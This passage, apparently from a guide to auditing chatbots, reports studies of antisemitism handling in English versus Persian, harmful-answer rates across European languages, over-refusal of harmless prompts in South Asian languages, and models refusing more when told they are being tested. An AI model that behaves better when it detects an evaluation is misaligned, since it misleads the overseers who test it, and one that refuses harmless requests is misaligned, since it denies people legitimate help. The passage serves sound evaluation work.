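ADL also scores what it calls anti-Zionist bias. The models generally did better at refuting older tropes about Jews than at answering anti-Zionist or extremist claims. People disagree sharply about where criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitism, so anyone comparing models on anti-Zionist bias should read the prompts before relying on the score.

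### Differences between languages

ADL's most recent comparison, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (July 2026), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. It covers 800 replies collected in March, during the Iran war. All four chatbots rejected antisemitic claims less firmly in Persian than in English. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English replies and none in its Persian ones.

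The prompts included a question about whether Iran spreads antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* quotes one English reply saying that the Iranian government does so systematically, through state policy, media and education. The Persian reply said only that observers thought the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes was "sometimes blurred". The test used only eight prompts, all chosen by an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, and several were about the war. The results are therefore strong evidence about those questions but weaker evidence about Persian in general.

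Larger tests in other languages have also found gaps. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, sent 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages, covering 14 kinds of harm, including hate. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them in English and 34.6% in Latvian. For the much larger 70B version, the figures were 3.3% and 5.6%. Both models are now old, but a deployer choosing a small model should test it in every language its customers use.

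The gap does not always favour English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), researchers sent just under 200 harmful prompts in each language. They presented the prompts either as ordinary use or as an explicit test. The table gives the share that three models refused in English and in Kannada, a language of southern India:

| Model | English, ordinary use | Kannada, ordinary use | English, announced test | Kannada, announced test |
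|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 93.0% | 87.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 63.8% | 91.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 65.8% | 84.4% | 88.4% |

In ordinary use, Gemma's refusal rate was 21 percentage points higher in Kannada than in English, while Qwen3's was 17 points lower. With samples of this size, neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

Tests in each language need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything in Kannada would score 100% on the harmful prompts without showing good judgment. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, found that a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused around 22% to 33% in most of the languages, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused the least.

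Models can treat even simple biographical questions differently depending on the language. Noels and colleagues analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to requests for information about political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% were refusals, but the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused often in Russian. Claude and GPT-4o refused most in Chinese, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic.

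The groups that trigger refusals can also change with the language, so a tester should translate the pairs and repeat the test in other languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text so that it was no longer hateful, a task they should normally accept. In French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, wrongful refusals were most common for text about political ideologies. In Chinese, they were also frequent for sexual orientation and social class but fairly rare for religion. A model that passed an English test on Muslims and Christians could still treat other groups unequally in Chinese.

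Telling a model that it is being tested can hide these differences. When the prompts included such a notice, Qwen3's 17-point gap between English and Kannada shrank to under 3 points, and Qwen2.5 went from refusing less in Kannada than in English to refusing slightly more. Refusals rose in all 24 combinations of model and language. An auditor should therefore make the prompts look like ordinary requests, with no mention of safety or evaluation, and mix them with everyday requests.
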